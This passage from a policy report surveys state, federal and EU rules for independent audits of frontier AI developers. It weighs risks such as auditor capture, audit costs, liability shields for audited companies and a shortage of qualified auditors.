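Supporters of an earlier version included Oakland Privacy and the Transparency Coalition, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, while technology industry groups opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a registry was premature without standards for auditors' work, according to *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), Citizen Portal's AI-written summary of a hearing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by having the agency start on criteria a year before the registry has to open.

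Illinois does not license auditors, so its companies could use California's list to find candidates. But California may not have designated any IVOs by then, because the first Illinois audits fall due from the same day as California's deadline for publishing its criteria.

### Connecticut and the states behind it

Connecticut put its pilot into a wide-ranging consumer protection law. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations for the pilot, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). A very similar earlier version was meant to test whether outside checks can ensure that companies follow state laws on AI and data privacy, according to an official summary from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). That version was due to start on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems.

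A company that volunteers for an audit and passes can get in return what Kalkar and colleagues describe as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, says that under this arrangement the government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts check them.

The pilot's best feature is that a policy institute at the University of Connecticut must evaluate it and make recommendations. The institute should compare the volunteers with similar companies that stayed out, since careful companies may be the first to apply. It could also send a second team to repeat some of the checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

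Other states are further behind. Virginia has ordered a study, which Transparency Coalition expects to lead to a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence that the state could withdraw if an auditor's methods became obsolete. Few other proposals include such a rule, and it would suit a field where a good test can become useless within a year.

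### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and companies that do not sign it must show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

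During the drafting, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that outside assessment should be compulsory unless a company had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. They pointed out that EU law already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers.

The final code requires a company that signs it to test its own model and also to have qualified, independent outsiders test the model for each serious risk. But the company can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searches early and finds nobody suitable. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 working days, or four weeks.

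 The AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules, receives the company's reasoning in a report on each model and can challenge it.

The outside work counts as evaluation under this report's definitions because it tests the model. The company must give the AI Office any reports from outside evaluators, or explain why it has none. The public may get a summary. Since August 2026 the AI Office has had much stronger enforcement powers than Illinois law provides: it can demand information, run its own evaluations and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

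### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed an audit law, but Kalkar and colleagues describe two proposals from mid-2026. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, would have IVOs licensed by the government's AI testing centre audit frontier developers twice a year. It would also override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to get an assessment every six months from an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department.

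OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. OpenAI may sincerely want the audits, but it would also gain from one set of federal rules replacing many state ones.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that a revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. It also describes two rival proposals. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

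The Illinois Act lets a company follow a federal rule instead of the state's audit requirement if the state accepts that the federal rule is broadly equivalent and includes audits at least as demanding. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate audits, provided that Illinois interprets "equivalent" strictly.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 creates no legal duty. It has four commitments, including outside audits, and originally gave no dates for them. In early December the six companies that had signed it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan sets out the dates:

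- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The timetable sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and still have no finished audit a year later. The accord also does not define an auditor, so Anthropic and OpenAI might say that their existing evaluators count.

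The dates are still useful, because anyone can ask each company on 1 January whom it has hired. Customers and journalists should also ask what the auditor will check, what else it sells to the company, and whether it will publish its conclusions. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business relationships before the work begins, and the companies could easily require this in their contracts with auditors.

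### Could the big firms capture the system?

When a law creates a market for audits, the work may go to firms that depend on the companies they audit. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned of this risk in 2021, before the Digital Services Act passed, reasoning that a few auditors would compete for a few very large clients. Accounting firms played a large role in the first audits, which is consistent with the warning but does not show that the firms were lenient.

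California's laws carry a similar risk. AB 1405 excuses licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules, because another state board already regulates them. This avoids duplicate regulation, but it also makes it easier for big accounting firms to enter the market. SB 813 requires working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies, as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know how the systems work and may expose each other's self-serving proposals, but they all have an interest in easy audits.

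The danger of capture is a better argument for improving the rules than for having no law, because without a law the companies would choose the auditors, the questions and the criteria anyway. California's agency could start by publishing every draft standard with the name of the company or group that proposed it.

### Who can afford an audit?

Desai warns that expensive audits could shut out small developers. The Illinois law largely avoids this by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the audit. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately reliable audit would cost $1 million or more, so the smallest company covered might spend around 0.2% of its revenue.

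The cost could still reach small companies indirectly if large customers start to demand an audit from every supplier. Soder and Oueslati argue that compulsory audits of the big developers would help. A start-up that builds on a frontier model can't make the developer answer its questions, but if an auditor has already checked the model, the start-up has less to check itself. This saves money only if the audit report is detailed enough to use, and the start-up would still have to test its own product.

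### Should an audit protect a company in court?

The rewards for certification are the most contentious part of these laws. In 2025 an early version of SB 813 offered developers a "rebuttable presumption" that they had taken reasonable care if a recognised private body had certified their product (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified chatbot had injured someone, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise, probably without seeing the developer's files.

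Lawmakers removed this. Under the final law, the fact that a company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A judge or jury can ask who did the audit, what it covered and what it found. This is a much better rule while audits vary so much in quality, because it lets a careful company benefit from a thorough audit without automatically rewarding shallow ones.

The argument for stronger legal protection is that companies otherwise have little reason to volunteer for audits. Cooley warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence against the company. It advises clients to consider legal privilege, the rule that keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. A company could use a private practice audit to find and fix its faults, but it could also use one to learn which questions to keep out of the official audit.

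Regulators could promise to reduce the penalty for a fault that an audit uncovers and the company quickly fixes. This narrower promise would be better than protecting the company from the consequences of harm. The company would have a reason to look for faults, and injured people would keep their right to sue.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would instead bar people from suing an IVO except for wilful misconduct, Kalkar and colleagues report. Some limit on liability is reasonable, because an auditor that earned $1 million from a job could not pay for a catastrophe, and few firms would take the work if a single mistake could ruin them. But the proposed immunity would cover even extreme carelessness, as long as it was not deliberate. When the auditee pays, the fear of a lawsuit is one of the few pressures on an auditor to be strict. Lawmakers could cap damages at several times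 the fee and give no protection to auditors who skip basic checks.

### Are there enough auditors?

MultiState notes that the Illinois law gives the field about a year and a half from passage to build the necessary expertise. The six companies in the White House accord have only weeks. The Illinois law also calls for audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist specifically for frontier AI.

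Soder and Oueslati reply that a legal duty creates demand, which persuades people to train as auditors and encourages investors to fund new firms. This is plausible, especially given the delay before the first Illinois audits. But demand alone can attract people who sell cheap certificates, as Gujarat's pollution audits showed.

The Illinois audits may need fewer rare specialists than expected. Ordinary auditors and computer security firms can already check whether a company followed its written plan, kept its records and limited access to its model weights. They would need help to judge whether a test for biological weapons was any good, but a lead auditor could hire a biologist for that. Firms may do only the familiar checks, however, because the Act doesn't clearly require more.

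Companies could also use a shortage of evaluators as an excuse to avoid outside evaluation. Under the EU code, a company that finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, and only the company knows how hard it looked. The AI Office could ask for the text of the public call, the fee on offer and the reasons for rejecting each applicant, to see whether the company lacked qualified applicants or turned them down.
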